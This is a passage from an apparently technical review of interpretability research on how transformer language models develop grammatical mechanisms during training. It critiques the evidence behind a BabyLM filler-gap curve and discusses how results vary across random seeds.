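*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) tests how long parts of a network must stay trainable. The experiments froze one layer at a time, at different points in training, while the rest continued to learn. Early freezing delayed the later stages of learning, which is weaker evidence for a critical period than a permanent deficit would be. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, could usually be frozen sooner than the others.

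Late exposure to a first language is harder to simulate because the model would first need training on something other than language, so Constantinescu and colleagues left it out. Testing late exposure to a single construction would be easier. Researchers could remove all wh-questions from the first part of the BabyLM corpus, add the same number to a later part, and use DAS to compare the resulting filler-gap mechanism with that of a model trained on wh-questions from the start.

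### Settling into a final form

A mechanism can still be developing when a model already performs well. Yao and colleagues kept tracking the components behind agreement after accuracy had levelled off. At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated contribution and found the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. The table shows the size of this group in Pythia-1b and in four of the ten runs of the smaller model.

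| Run | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In every run, a group of several hundred neurons shrank to a few dozen or fewer. Most neurons in the smaller groups had already been in the larger ones. In Pythia-1b, for example, all 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they have not tested this.

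The shrinkage was not permanent in four of the ten smaller models, whose groups were larger at the end than at step 50,000. Two of these, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden setbacks in training. Seed 3 kept its ability to handle agreement through the setback, but its final group of 30 neurons had none in common with the 12 it had relied on before. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it.

Small fluctuations in the table may not be real, because the researchers tested only groups whose sizes were powers of two and estimated the values in between. The result also depends on the threshold, since the group in Pythia-1b grew again at the end of training when they required 70% instead of 50%. They attribute this growth to the model's increasing reliance on neurons they did not count, at the position where it predicts the verb.

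The most important attention heads changed as well. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1b carried most of the information about grammatical number from the subject to the verb, and a head in layer 13 contributed very little. By step 18,000, the layer 13 head was the most important. At the end of training, it was 67% necessary and 68% sufficient by itself, while the head that had originally been most important had almost no effect. Many of the neurons that had worked with the old head now worked with the new one. The most important head also changed in six of the ten smaller models.

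Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons from the final checkpoint of Pythia-1b. The circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. It worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. Little of this circuit was in use at step 2,000, although the model was already more accurate then than at the end of training.

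Whether this counts as a change of mechanism depends on whether a mechanism is defined by its algorithm or by the components that carry it out. Yao and colleagues report that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed the same during training, while the circuit's components and size could change. The algorithm of the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b is also stable. The circuit always identifies the number of the subject, carries it forward and uses it to choose the verb.

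A more detailed description shows that the path of the information changed during training. At step 5,000, the new head took its information almost entirely from the subject. By the end, it also took a substantial amount from the preposition, which had about half as much effect as the subject. So some of the information now passed through the preposition before reaching the head, much as it came to pass through an intermediate position in the polarity and filler-gap sentences.

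In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked features instead of neurons and heads, and found continuing change. They used a crosscoder, a network that learns a single list of features for several checkpoints and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the few features active at a time. Their list had 16,384 features. Because the checkpoints share the list, researchers can see whether a feature at one checkpoint still matters at another.

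To measure this, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if a feature were set to zero. They then divide the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at all checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints scores 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

One study compared Pythia-1b after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Many of the features that mattered early responded to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". At 4 billion tokens, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". The last checkpoint had a feature for prepositions, whose score of 0.99 means it had almost no effect at the other two. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although the features behind it changed.

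The scores are proportions, so a feature with very small effects can have the same profile as an important one. Bayazit and colleagues therefore concentrate on the features with the largest effects. They acknowledge that the results depend on which checkpoints they chose, that people had to interpret each feature from examples, and that their gradient-based estimates do not guarantee a causal effect.

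The 4-billion-token checkpoint corresponds to about step 2,000, where Yao and colleagues found that agreement was already accurate. Both studies found that the internal changes continue after that point, but they examined the same pretraining run of Pythia-1b. The ten runs of the smaller model are better evidence that such changes are common.

### Finding changes without choosing a phenomenon first

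In each of these studies, researchers looked for something they had chosen in advance, such as agreement or syntactic attention, so they would have missed a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Wang and colleagues tried to find structure without first deciding what to look for. Their model was a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP neurons.

They calculated the susceptibility of each head for a large number of tokens in context. For a head C and a token y that follows a context x, it is:

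χ = −Cov[φ, surprisal of y − average loss]

Cov is the covariance over many small random changes to the weights, which the method selects so that most do little harm to the model's predictions overall. The term φ is the increase in average loss when only the weights of head C change. If changes to the head that harm the model overall tend to make y especially surprising, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict y. If those changes tend to make y less surprising, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably makes y harder to predict.

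Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers used UMAP, a standard method, to plot the tokens in two dimensions, with tokens close together if they had similar susceptibilities. They repeated this at several checkpoints. At step 900, different kinds of token were largely mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the others as the induction circuit developed.

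The map also showed an unexpected group, made up of spaces that followed other spaces. This group stuck out from the rest, and spaces with more spaces before them tended to lie further out. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to count spaces, probably using many heads together, but they do not yet know how. Maps from four pretraining runs looked similar, although the heads used for tasks such as induction differed between runs.

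UMAP can distort distances, and spaces are probably prominent partly because of how this model splits text into tokens. The researchers also interpreted the map using eight predefined categories of token, none of them grammatical, so a group of words that follow gaps might have been on the map but gone unrecognised. Researchers could look for such a group by labelling these words in advance or by inspecting each unexplained group. They could then test by intervention whether the model uses the structure to predict those words.

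## What a rising curve can and cannot establish

In the caption to their main graph, Desai and Nair describe the filler-gap effect in the BabyLM model as increasing monotonically with training, which means that it never falls from one checkpoint to the next. The shape of this curve does not establish that the mechanism formed gradually, because it does not guarantee that a higher ODDS means more of the mechanism is in place, or that the growth continued throughout training instead of happening in short bursts.

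### ODDS depends on the model's behaviour

ODDS combines how strongly a filler affects the model's prediction with how much of that effect the swapped direction reproduces. The sufficiency formula from Yao and colleagues separates these two quantities.

Let G be the average of log [P("him") / P("?")]. Its value is G_base on sentences without a filler, G_source on sentences with one, and G_swapped on sentences without a filler after the intervention. The two terms of the ODDS formula are the log ratio before the swap and the same ratio, inverted, after it. Averaged over many pairs, this gives:

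average ODDS = G_base − G_swapped

This is also the numerator of the sufficiency formula. Multiplying sufficiency by its denominator therefore gives:

average ODDS = sufficiency × (G_base − G_source)

The last factor is the model's total behavioural gap, which is how much its preference changes when the sentence itself changes. It can be measured without any intervention. It is the wh-licensing score, with "him" and the question mark as the two test words and natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms.

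Suppose that a direction always has a sufficiency of 0.8 while the behavioural gap grows:

| Stage of training | Total gap | Sufficiency | ODDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Late | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

By Desai and Nair's thresholds, this invented model progresses from little effect to moderate structure and then to a strong mechanism, even though the direction accounts for 80% of the filler's influence at every stage. The same three ODDS values would result if the gap were 12 from the start and sufficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.4 and then 0.8. In that case, the model would already behave correctly at the early stage, but the direction would carry most of the filler's influence only later.

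A growing gap is a real change, because the filler has more influence on the prediction and something inside the model must produce that influence. But the change may have little to do with how the model represents fillers. A transformer computes a score for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. Doubling all the scores doubles every log odds, and so doubles ODDS, without changing which word is more probable in any sentence. The ODDS curve will therefore rise even if the model's predictions only become more confident during training.

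The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues assembled in Pythia-1b shows how much the gap matters. Every row below uses the same circuit and checkpoint, and only the sentence type differs. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Beginning of sentence | Total gap | Sufficiency | Implied ODDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 6.96 | 83% | 5.8 |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 8.60 | 80% | 6.9 |
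| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 8.96 | 89% | 8.0 |
| "The guard" | 12.98 | 78% | 10.1 |

The simplest sentences have the highest ODDS and the lowest sufficiency. If we looked only at ODDS, the circuit would seem moderately strong in the first row and strong in the last.

Reporting sufficiency instead of ODDS would not solve the problem for early checkpoints, because the gap is close to zero when a model has barely begun to learn a pattern, and dividing by it magnifies any error. With a gap of 0.1, an ODDS of 0.8 would give a sufficiency of 800%. Yao and colleagues leave the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of attention heads for this reason. Plotting the gap and ODDS side by side is safer, with sufficiency calculated only where the gap is clearly above zero. Desai and Nair do not report the gap, but they could obtain it with little extra computation, because DAS already requires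 running the model on both sentences of each pair.

### Effects that DAS creates

Sufficiency can exceed 100% with DAS, even though it looks like a proportion. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers and the model's preference depends only on the second. If the source activation minus the base activation is (4, 3), swapping the whole activation moves the preference by 3.

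DAS can produce a larger effect by tilting its direction towards the first number, where the two sentences differ more. Along the direction (0.45, 0.89), the activations differ by 4.47. The swap therefore changes the second number by 0.89 × 4.47, or about 4, which is a sufficiency of 133%. Training favours this direction because it only rewards making the source sentence's continuation more likely.

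Now suppose the difference is (4, 0). The sentences differ only in a number that the output ignores, so swapping the whole activation does nothing. DAS can still move the preference by 2, using the direction (0.71, 0.71). This is the same effect that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated with their tiny network. If the output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights w, and d is the difference between the two activations, the best possible direction gives:

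largest effect = (|w| |d| + w·d) / 2

Here w·d is the effect of swapping the whole activation, and |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. The product |w||d| can be large even when w·d is zero. It can also grow during training if activations become larger or the output becomes more sensitive to them, even if the model never learns to use the difference between the sentences. The formula is only a rough approximation for a real transformer, where the layers after a swap are not linear, but it shows how ODDS could rise for reasons unrelated to grammar.

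In the appendix to CausalGym, Arora and colleagues give figures for whole-activation swaps, averaged across layers as in their main results. One task, the closest to Desai and Nair's, contrasts "I know that the uncle grabbed", which needs an object such as "him", with "I know what the uncle grabbed", which can end there.

| Pythia model | ODDS, DAS | ODDS, whole activation | Selectivity, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
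| 14M weights | 5.72 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| 70M | 9.54 | 3.94 | 2.76 |
| 160M | 10.14 | 4.09 | 2.69 |
| 1B | 10.69 | 3.70 | 1.23 |
| 6.9B | 11.15 | 3.39 | 1.27 |

In each of these models, changing one dimension has more than twice the effect of replacing the entire activation. Between the models with 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, the DAS effect increases by 1.6, while the effect of full replacement falls by about 0.6 and selectivity falls by more than half. These are fully trained models of different sizes, but the same divergence could occur between checkpoints of one model, and a graph of the DAS effect alone would not show it.

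DAS can even produce a sizeable effect where the model has learned nothing relevant. In another CausalGym task, several clauses separate the filler from its gap, in sentences like "I know what the nurse said the pilot believed the actor claimed the farmer thinks the author wrote". The Pythia model with 160 million weights performs at chance on these sentences, and swapping whole activations gives an ODDS of only 0.02. DAS scores 4.33, which would count as emerging to moderate structure under Desai and Nair's thresholds. Subtracting the control task's score leaves 1.44, so the control removes most but not all of the spurious effect.

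Sutter and colleagues report a similar result. Using their more flexible maps, they found an alignment with the algorithm for the task about Mary and John even in the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Desai and Nair report neither a control task nor a score for an untrained copy of the BabyLM model. They describe values near 0 as comparable to random baselines, but CausalGym's random directions are too easy a comparison for DAS because they are untrained and score 0.05 or less on average.

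DAS found an effect of only about 0.8 at the first checkpoint, when the model had seen very little text, so it would probably score low on an untrained copy too. But a low score at the start of training cannot show how much of the score at 100 million words comes from DAS itself. The CausalGym averages imply that DAS with arbitrary words has an effect of at least 2.1 in the smallest Pythia model and at least 7.5 in the largest. If this effect also grows as a model trains, the BabyLM curve would need a control task at every checkpoint.

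### The choice of layer, settings and thresholds

At each checkpoint, Desai and Nair report the highest ODDS from a set of layers. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, even when each measurement is correct on average. If 12 layers have no true effect and their scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score will average about 0.5. Across all 72 combinations of layer and position, it will average about 0.7, close to the value Desai and Nair found at 1 million words.

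The actual bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. It matters most early in training, when effects are small. Later, when a few layers clearly stand out, choosing the highest-scoring layer adds little bias. Averaging over intervention seeds does not remove the bias if researchers pick the best layer separately for each seed. They can avoid it by choosing the layer with one set of sentences and seeds, then reporting that layer's score on another set.

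Taking the maximum can also hide a change of location. Yao and colleagues score each attention head in Pythia-1b by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The highest score stayed between 41% and 67% from step 1,000 to the end of training, but three different heads had the highest score in turn. The mechanism would look fairly stable on a graph of the maximum. Marking the layer and position of the maximum at each checkpoint would show such a change.

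The DAS settings may distort the curve in the opposite direction from selecting the best layer. Desai and Nair chose the number and size of the updates by testing values at the 100-million checkpoint, where the effect was strong, and kept CausalGym's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the direction. They used the same settings everywhere. A weaker signal may take longer to find, in which case the early scores are too low and the curve is too steep.

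Arora and colleagues' tests of learning rates show how large this effect can be. At a rate of 0.001, DAS ended with an average ODDS of 1.63 for the Pythia model with 14 million weights and 5.57 for the one with 70 million. At a rate of 0.005, the scores were 3.91 and 7.55. Raising the rate reduced the ratio of the larger model's score to the smaller one's from 3.4 to 1.9.

DAS also took longer to reach its final score on the smaller model. At the higher rate, it reached 95% of its final score within 25 updates on the larger model, but only 65% on the smaller one. A weakly trained checkpoint may differ from a small finished model, so we can't use these figures to estimate the size of any error in the BabyLM curve. Repeating the search for good settings at the checkpoints for 1, 5 and 10 million words would show how large it is. The search would also need to be repeated for the control task,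 because better settings make it easier for DAS to create effects of its own.

The thresholds have a weaker basis than their source suggests. Desai and Nair derived the cutoffs of 3 for an emerging mechanism and 8 for a strong one from the average ODDS of a small and a large Pythia model, 3.94 and 9.95. Arora and colleagues did not propose either cutoff. Both averages cover 29 tasks with very different scores. The largest model chooses the correct verb 99% of the time after phrases such as "The guard behind the managers", but its ODDS on this task is only 4.93. That score falls between the two cutoffs, as does the 4.33 for the task on which a smaller model performs at chance.

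The thresholds are also easier to reach with a maximum across layers than with an average. If half of a model's layers had an ODDS of 2 and half had 9, the average of 5.5 would count as moderate structure, while the maximum of 9 would count as a strong mechanism.

These problems also affect any estimate of when the mechanism emerges. With a threshold of 3, the estimate is around 10 million words of training data, and with a threshold of 8 it is around 50 million. A better threshold would be based on the BabyLM model's own scores on control tasks. Researchers could specify in advance that the mechanism has emerged when the filler-gap effect exceeds nearly all of these scores and continues to do so at later checkpoints.

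### Differences between checkpoints are not a trend

Desai and Nair support the rise with an F test, F(18, 4537) = 264.3, p < .001. An F test compares the variation between groups, here the 19 checkpoints, with the variation within them. The 18 is one less than the number of checkpoints, so the analysis estimated a separate mean for each checkpoint instead of fitting a slope.

The test does not use the order of the checkpoints. If someone swapped the labels of whole checkpoints, so that all the scores from 1 million words were labelled as scores from 50 million, for example, F would still be 264.3. The result is strong evidence that the means are not all equal, but the evidence that later means are higher comes from the graph.

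The numbers also imply 4,560 measurements, or an average of 240 per checkpoint. With that many measurements, the means are fairly precise, but they all come from the same pretraining run, so the small p-value is not evidence that another run would develop the same way.

Several standard tests do use order:

- Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of checkpoints. With 19 checkpoints there are 171 pairs. If the later checkpoint had the higher mean in 165 pairs and the lower mean in 6, the correlation would be (165 − 6) / 171 = 0.93.
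- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test makes the same kind of comparison with individual measurements instead of means.
- Page's test ranks the checkpoints separately for each intervention seed, then tests whether the ranks follow the predicted order. It suits this design well, provided that researchers use the same seeds at every checkpoint.

A curve with a dip can still pass all of these tests, because they test for an overall upward trend. Testing whether the curve ever falls requires a different method, such as isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never decreases. For scores of 1, 4, 3 and 8, that curve is 1, 3.5, 3.5 and 8. The researcher then tests whether the actual scores depart from it by more than noise would explain. If they do not, the curve may still have a dip too small to detect.

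Desai and Nair compared all 171 pairs of checkpoints, correcting for multiple comparisons, but do not list the results. The 18 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints would be the most useful, since they would show where the effect clearly rose and where it may have stayed level.

### A monotonic rise can be abrupt

Scores of 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9 never fall, but all the growth occurs between two checkpoints. The BabyLM curve passes through about 3 at 10 million words and about 8 at 50 million, so a single jump cannot explain all of its growth. It is harder to tell whether the growth was smooth, partly because of how the graph presents it.

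Desai and Nair plot exposure on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Between 1 and 10 million words, ODDS rises by about 2.2. Between 10 and 100 million, it rises by about 7.6, so the effect appears to take off after 10 million. The rate per word gives the opposite impression:

| Exposure (million words) | Approximate ODDS | Increase per million words |
|---|---|---|
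| 1 to 10 | 0.8 to 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 to 50 | 3 to 8 | 0.13 |
| 50 to 100 | 8 to 10.6 | 0.05 |

These values are rough, and they may not all come from the same combination of training and test sentences. But they suggest that the effect grew fastest per word during the first 10 million words, the period in which Desai and Nair describe it as weak or absent. A logarithmic axis makes sense if each doubling of exposure matters about equally, and a linear one if each additional word does. Researchers who report when growth was fastest should say whether they mean per word or per doubling.

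A logarithmic axis also stretches early changes. On a graph from 1 million to 100 million words, a jump between 1 and 2 million takes up 15% of the width and looks like a slope. A jump between 90 and 91 million would take up about 0.2%, but the graph can't show a change that narrow because there are no checkpoints between 90 and 100 million.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what a curve can show on any axis. After the first 10 million words, the checkpoints are 10 million words apart, which is nearly 2,000 steps at 1.6 tokens per word and 8,192 tokens per step. If ODDS rose from 3 to 5 between two checkpoints, the change could have taken all of those steps or only 50 of them, and the curve would look the same. In the first 10 million words, the checkpoints are only about 200 steps apart, so that part of the curve is better evidence about speed. However, the effects there are small enough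 for noise and selection to matter more.

The average may also hide sudden changes that happened at a different time for each of the 30 test verbs. It would rise smoothly, too, if DAS found a good direction with only one intervention seed at first and then with more and more of them. At 100 million words, the scores vary considerably even when DAS is trained and tested on the same construction, with a standard deviation of 2.11 for wh-questions and 3.24 for topicalization. Separate curves for each verb and each seed would show whether the individual changes were gradual.

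### What the BabyLM curve supports

The curve remains good evidence of a large change. At 1 million words, the best direction DAS could find shifted the odds by a factor of about 2. At 100 million, with the same settings, it shifted them by a factor of nearly 40,000 when Desai and Nair trained and tested it on wh-questions. Noise and the choice of layer cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. The effects also grew when they tested a direction on the other construction, which makes it less likely that DAS was only fitting the sentences it trained on.

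The curve most likely rose because the model came to rely much more, over its first 100 million words, on some difference between sentences with and without a filler. We don't know how much of the rise reflects a better representation of fillers, greater confidence or the flexibility of DAS.

Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing the size of the effect and measuring how complicated an intervention must be to produce it. Sutter and colleagues found that, as a Pythia model trained, progressively simpler maps were enough for a near-perfect match to the algorithm. In the BabyLM model, researchers could count how many dimensions they need to swap at each checkpoint to reproduce 80% of the total behavioural gap. If the model only became more confident, this number would not change, because the effect and the gap would grow by the same factor. The method would still need a control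 task, and it would not work at checkpoints where the gap is close to zero.

Desai and Nair trained a new direction at every checkpoint, so their rising curve cannot establish whether the mechanism stayed the same. Researchers could take the direction from the 100-million-word checkpoint and apply it to earlier checkpoints of the same run. If it worked well at 50 million words, the model probably already represented fillers in a similar way. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the direction might have rotated while the rest of the mechanism stayed the same, or the circuit might have changed, which can happen even when behaviour is stable.

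| Claim | Evidence from the BabyLM curve | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The causal effect grows | ODDS is far higher at 100 million words than at 1 million | A control task at every checkpoint, a test of order, and the total behavioural gap alongside ODDS |
| The mechanism emerges at a particular exposure | ODDS reaches about 3 at 10 million words and 8 at around 50 million | An untrained baseline, DAS settings suited to early checkpoints, separate data for choosing the layer, and a threshold fixed in advance |
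| The mechanism forms gradually | Intermediate scores rule out a single jump | Sufficiency where the gap allows it, closer checkpoints, separate curves for verbs and intervention seeds, and more pretraining runs |
| The same mechanism is at work throughout | None, because each checkpoint has its own direction and best layer | The location of the maximum at each checkpoint, tests of one direction across checkpoints, and circuit analysis |

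## How much results vary between random seeds

The BabyLM curve comes from a single pretraining run. If the organisers trained the same architecture on the same corpus again from different starting weights, the filler-gap effect might pass 8 at 30 million words, at 90 million, or never. Desai and Nair used several random seeds, but only to repeat their measurements on one model, so their results don't show how much separately trained models differ.

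### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so a program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs with that seed. A pretraining seed fixes a run's starting weights, the order of its training text, or both. An intervention seed fixes the random choices in a later measurement, which for DAS are the initial direction and the sentence pairs it samples. The choice of test items also adds variation, because a different set of 30 verbs would have given somewhat different scores.

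*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated runs. It adds nine runs of each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, to the originals, for a total of fifty. Pretraining seeds differ in what they control, and here each seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. The software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new shuffle produces sequences that no other run contains.

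A seed can also change which text a model learns from. The *childes gpt2 ladder* models use the GPT-2 small architecture and are trained on different amounts of transcribed speech from CHILDES. The conversations are shuffled differently for each seed, and each model trains on as many from the start of the shuffled list as its word budget allows. Two models with the same word budget may therefore learn from different conversations. Training stops when predictions on held-out text no longer improve, so the amount of training can also differ between seeds.

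In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott describe the runs of the smallest Pythia model as sharing one sequence of batches and differing only in their starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the batches differed as well. If so, either factor could be responsible for any difference between these runs.

Researchers could separate the effects of starting weights and text order by training models from three sets of starting weights on each of three text orders, for nine runs in total. If runs with the same starting weights resembled each other more than runs with the same text order, the weights would matter more. A 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, cited in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), found the two factors about equally important. That study fine-tuned models that were already trained, so the balance may be different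 when training starts from scratch.

### What the error bands on the BabyLM curve cover

Desai and Nair report using at least six seeds for their main experiments, three for choosing the DAS settings, and at least two for the graph of animacy effects. They do not say what differs between seeds, but since there was only one pretraining run, the seeds most likely apply to the interventions.

The bands on their graphs extend one standard error either side of the mean. They indicate how far the average would probably move if someone ran DAS again on the same checkpoints, with sentences built from the same word lists. They don't account for variation across new verbs or new pretraining runs.

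Even the narrower uncertainty depends on how many measurements are independent. The 4,560 measurements in the statistical analysis include about 60 for each combination of training and test construction at each checkpoint. For wh-questions at 100 million words, the standard deviation is 2.11. If all 60 measurements are independent, the standard error is 2.11 / √60, or 0.27. If measurements with the same seed are nearly identical, there are effectively only six, and the standard error is 2.11 / √6, or 0.86. The actual standard error is between these two values.

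Exposure, transfer direction and animacy together account for 53% of the variation in Desai and Nair's scores. The remaining 47% includes differences between DAS fits and between samples of sentences, but cannot include differences between pretraining runs.

### The variance of an average over runs and fits

Suppose researchers train R models and fit DAS S times on each. The uncertainty of the overall average has two parts:

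variance of the average = run variance / R + fit variance / (R × S)

Run variance is how much the models' true scores differ, and fit variance is how much one model's score varies between DAS fits. The standard error is the square root of their total.

Suppose both standard deviations are 2, so both variances are 4. A standard deviation of 2 is close to the 2.11 above for DAS fits, but it is an assumption for pretraining runs, whose standard deviation can't be estimated from Desai and Nair's data.

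If the variance is 4 between runs and 4 between fits to the same run, a researcher with one run and six fits sees only the variation between fits and reports a standard error of √(4/6), or 0.82. The standard error for generalizing to new runs is larger, at √(4/1 + 4/6), or 2.16. Using six runs with one fit each lowers this to √(4/6 + 4/6), or 1.15, with the same number of fits.

| Pretraining runs | DAS fits per run | Standard error for new runs |
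|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.77 |

Extra fits of a single run cannot bring the standard error below 2. Even with six runs and one fit each, the usual 95% interval would extend about 3 points either side of the average, which is wide compared with thresholds at 3 and 8.

Researchers can estimate the run variance by fitting DAS at least twice on each model. The averages of different runs vary both because the models differ and because the fits add some noise. If the averages of six fits have a variance of 4.67 across runs, and the fits within a run have a variance of 4, the run variance is 4.67 − 4/6, or 4. With one fit per run, the standard error of the overall average is still correct, but researchers can't tell how much of it comes from differences between the models.

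The best number of fits depends on their cost:

fits per run = (fit standard deviation / run standard deviation) × √(cost of a run / cost of a fit)

If training a model takes 100 times as much compute as a DAS fit, and the standard deviation across training runs equals the standard deviation across fits within a run, ten fits per run is most efficient. Any remaining compute is better used for more runs.

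Test items are a third source of uncertainty. If every run is tested on the same verbs, the verbs' contribution to the variance is the variance between verbs divided by the number of verbs, and adding runs does not reduce this contribution. With 30 verbs and a standard deviation of 2 between them, the contribution to the standard error is 0.37, so the choice of verbs would matter much less than the choice of run.

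Comparisons within a run may be more reliable than the scores themselves. If one model has unusually high ODDS for every construction, subtracting one construction's score from another's cancels that advantage. But the difference can also vary between runs. At 100 million words, transfer from topicalization to wh-questions was 1.61 points stronger than transfer in the other direction. If that were the true average and the difference had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, about one run in seven would show stronger transfer from wh-questions to topicalization.

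### How averaging hides sudden changes

Averaging over runs can hide sudden changes, just as averaging over test verbs can. In each of ten runs, for example, ODDS might stay at 1 until the mechanism forms and then jump to 9. If the first run jumps at 10 million words, the next at 20 million, and so on up to 100 million, the average rises gradually from 1 to 9.

| Exposure (million words) | Runs that have jumped | Average ODDS |
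|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 70 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.0 |

The average score rises in a straight line, even though the score in every run jumped suddenly. At 50 million words the average is 5, a score that no run ever has. If two of the runs had never jumped, the average would level off at 7.4. That is below Desai and Nair's threshold for a strong mechanism, even though eight of the models would have a strong mechanism and the other two would have almost none.

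Plotting every run separately avoids the problem. Researchers can also shift each curve so that its fastest rise is at time zero, and then average the curves. In this example the shifted average would be a sharp step, whereas gradual runs would still average to a slope. Noisy data needs some care, because lining up the largest random fluctuation in each run creates an artificial step.

A spread between runs that widens and then narrows during training suggests that the runs make the same change at different times. In the example, the standard deviation is zero before the first jump, about 4 when half the runs have jumped, and zero again at the end.

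### Capabilities that appear at random times

Something similar happens in Pythia. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten runs at each of the five sizes. In their main task, the model receives a string followed by a copy missing its last token, and has to predict that token. They treat the capability as emerging at the first checkpoint where the correct token is the model's top prediction.

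The point in training at which a model learned the task varied widely between runs of the same size. Some runs of the smaller models never solved it, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped from one checkpoint to the next.

To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention weights of individual heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Imposing the attention weights of the 16 most effective heads recovered most of the improvement. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do much of the remaining computation, but did not yet attend to the right tokens. The effect may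 be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt they tested them on.

Experiments with an artificial task support this explanation. A one-layer transformer had to compute each of 16 output digits from three particular input digits. It learned the outputs in sudden steps, in an order that varied between seeds. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct digits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Longer inputs made the correct attention pattern much harder to find, while more attention heads helped, possibly because each head gives the model another chance to find it.

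A model learning filler-gap dependencies has a similar search problem, since it has to learn that one word, perhaps far back in the sentence, affects what follows the verb. This is only an analogy, because the relevant digits in the artificial task were always in the same positions, while a filler can appear at different distances from its gap.

The evidence for sudden change is also weaker when measured in log odds, the scale used for the BabyLM curve. If the log odds of a correct answer rise steadily from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, its probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, with most of the increase in the middle. Baherwani and colleagues are therefore correct that the jumps appear even on a continuous measure, but this does not establish that the underlying preference jumped.

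The date at which a mechanism emerges also depends on the test item. The same model learned to solve different examples of the copying task at different times, even though it relied partly on the same attention heads for them. In the runs with 410 million weights that solved every example, two examples shared on average 23% of the heads that mattered for either, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one run the overlap was only 7%. The date at which a run learns filler-gap dependencies may likewise be an average over verbs and fillers that the model learned to handle separately.

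None of the tasks was grammatical in the sense used in this research, though the one about Mary and John came closest. Most runs near the size of GPT-2 small never learned that task, even though Pythia models process far more text during training than the BabyLM baseline. A mechanism found in one released model of that size could well be missing from another.

### Grammatical outcomes with two peaks

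Models trained with different seeds can also end up with different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each combination of model size and training data. English speakers move the auxiliary of the main clause, so "My unicorn that does sing can move" becomes "Can my unicorn that does sing move?" A learner might instead move the first auxiliary and produce "Does my unicorn that sing can move?"

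Every question in the training data could be formed either by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the English rule, or by moving the first auxiliary. The only hint about which rule to use came from other sentences, some with a structure that favours the main-clause rule and some with a structure that favours the word-order rule. On test sentences where the rules give different results, a model that follows the English rule scores 100% and one that moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

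When 10% of the sentences favoured the English rule, average accuracy was about 80%, but few models scored near that average. One group scored 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Raising the share of these sentences made models more likely to learn the English rule, but even when all the sentences favoured it, some runs learned the other rule.

Each larger model behaved more consistently than the smaller ones, but larger models did not agree more with each other. When 90% of sentences favoured the English rule, three-layer models clustered around a score of 70%, apparently without following either rule systematically. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

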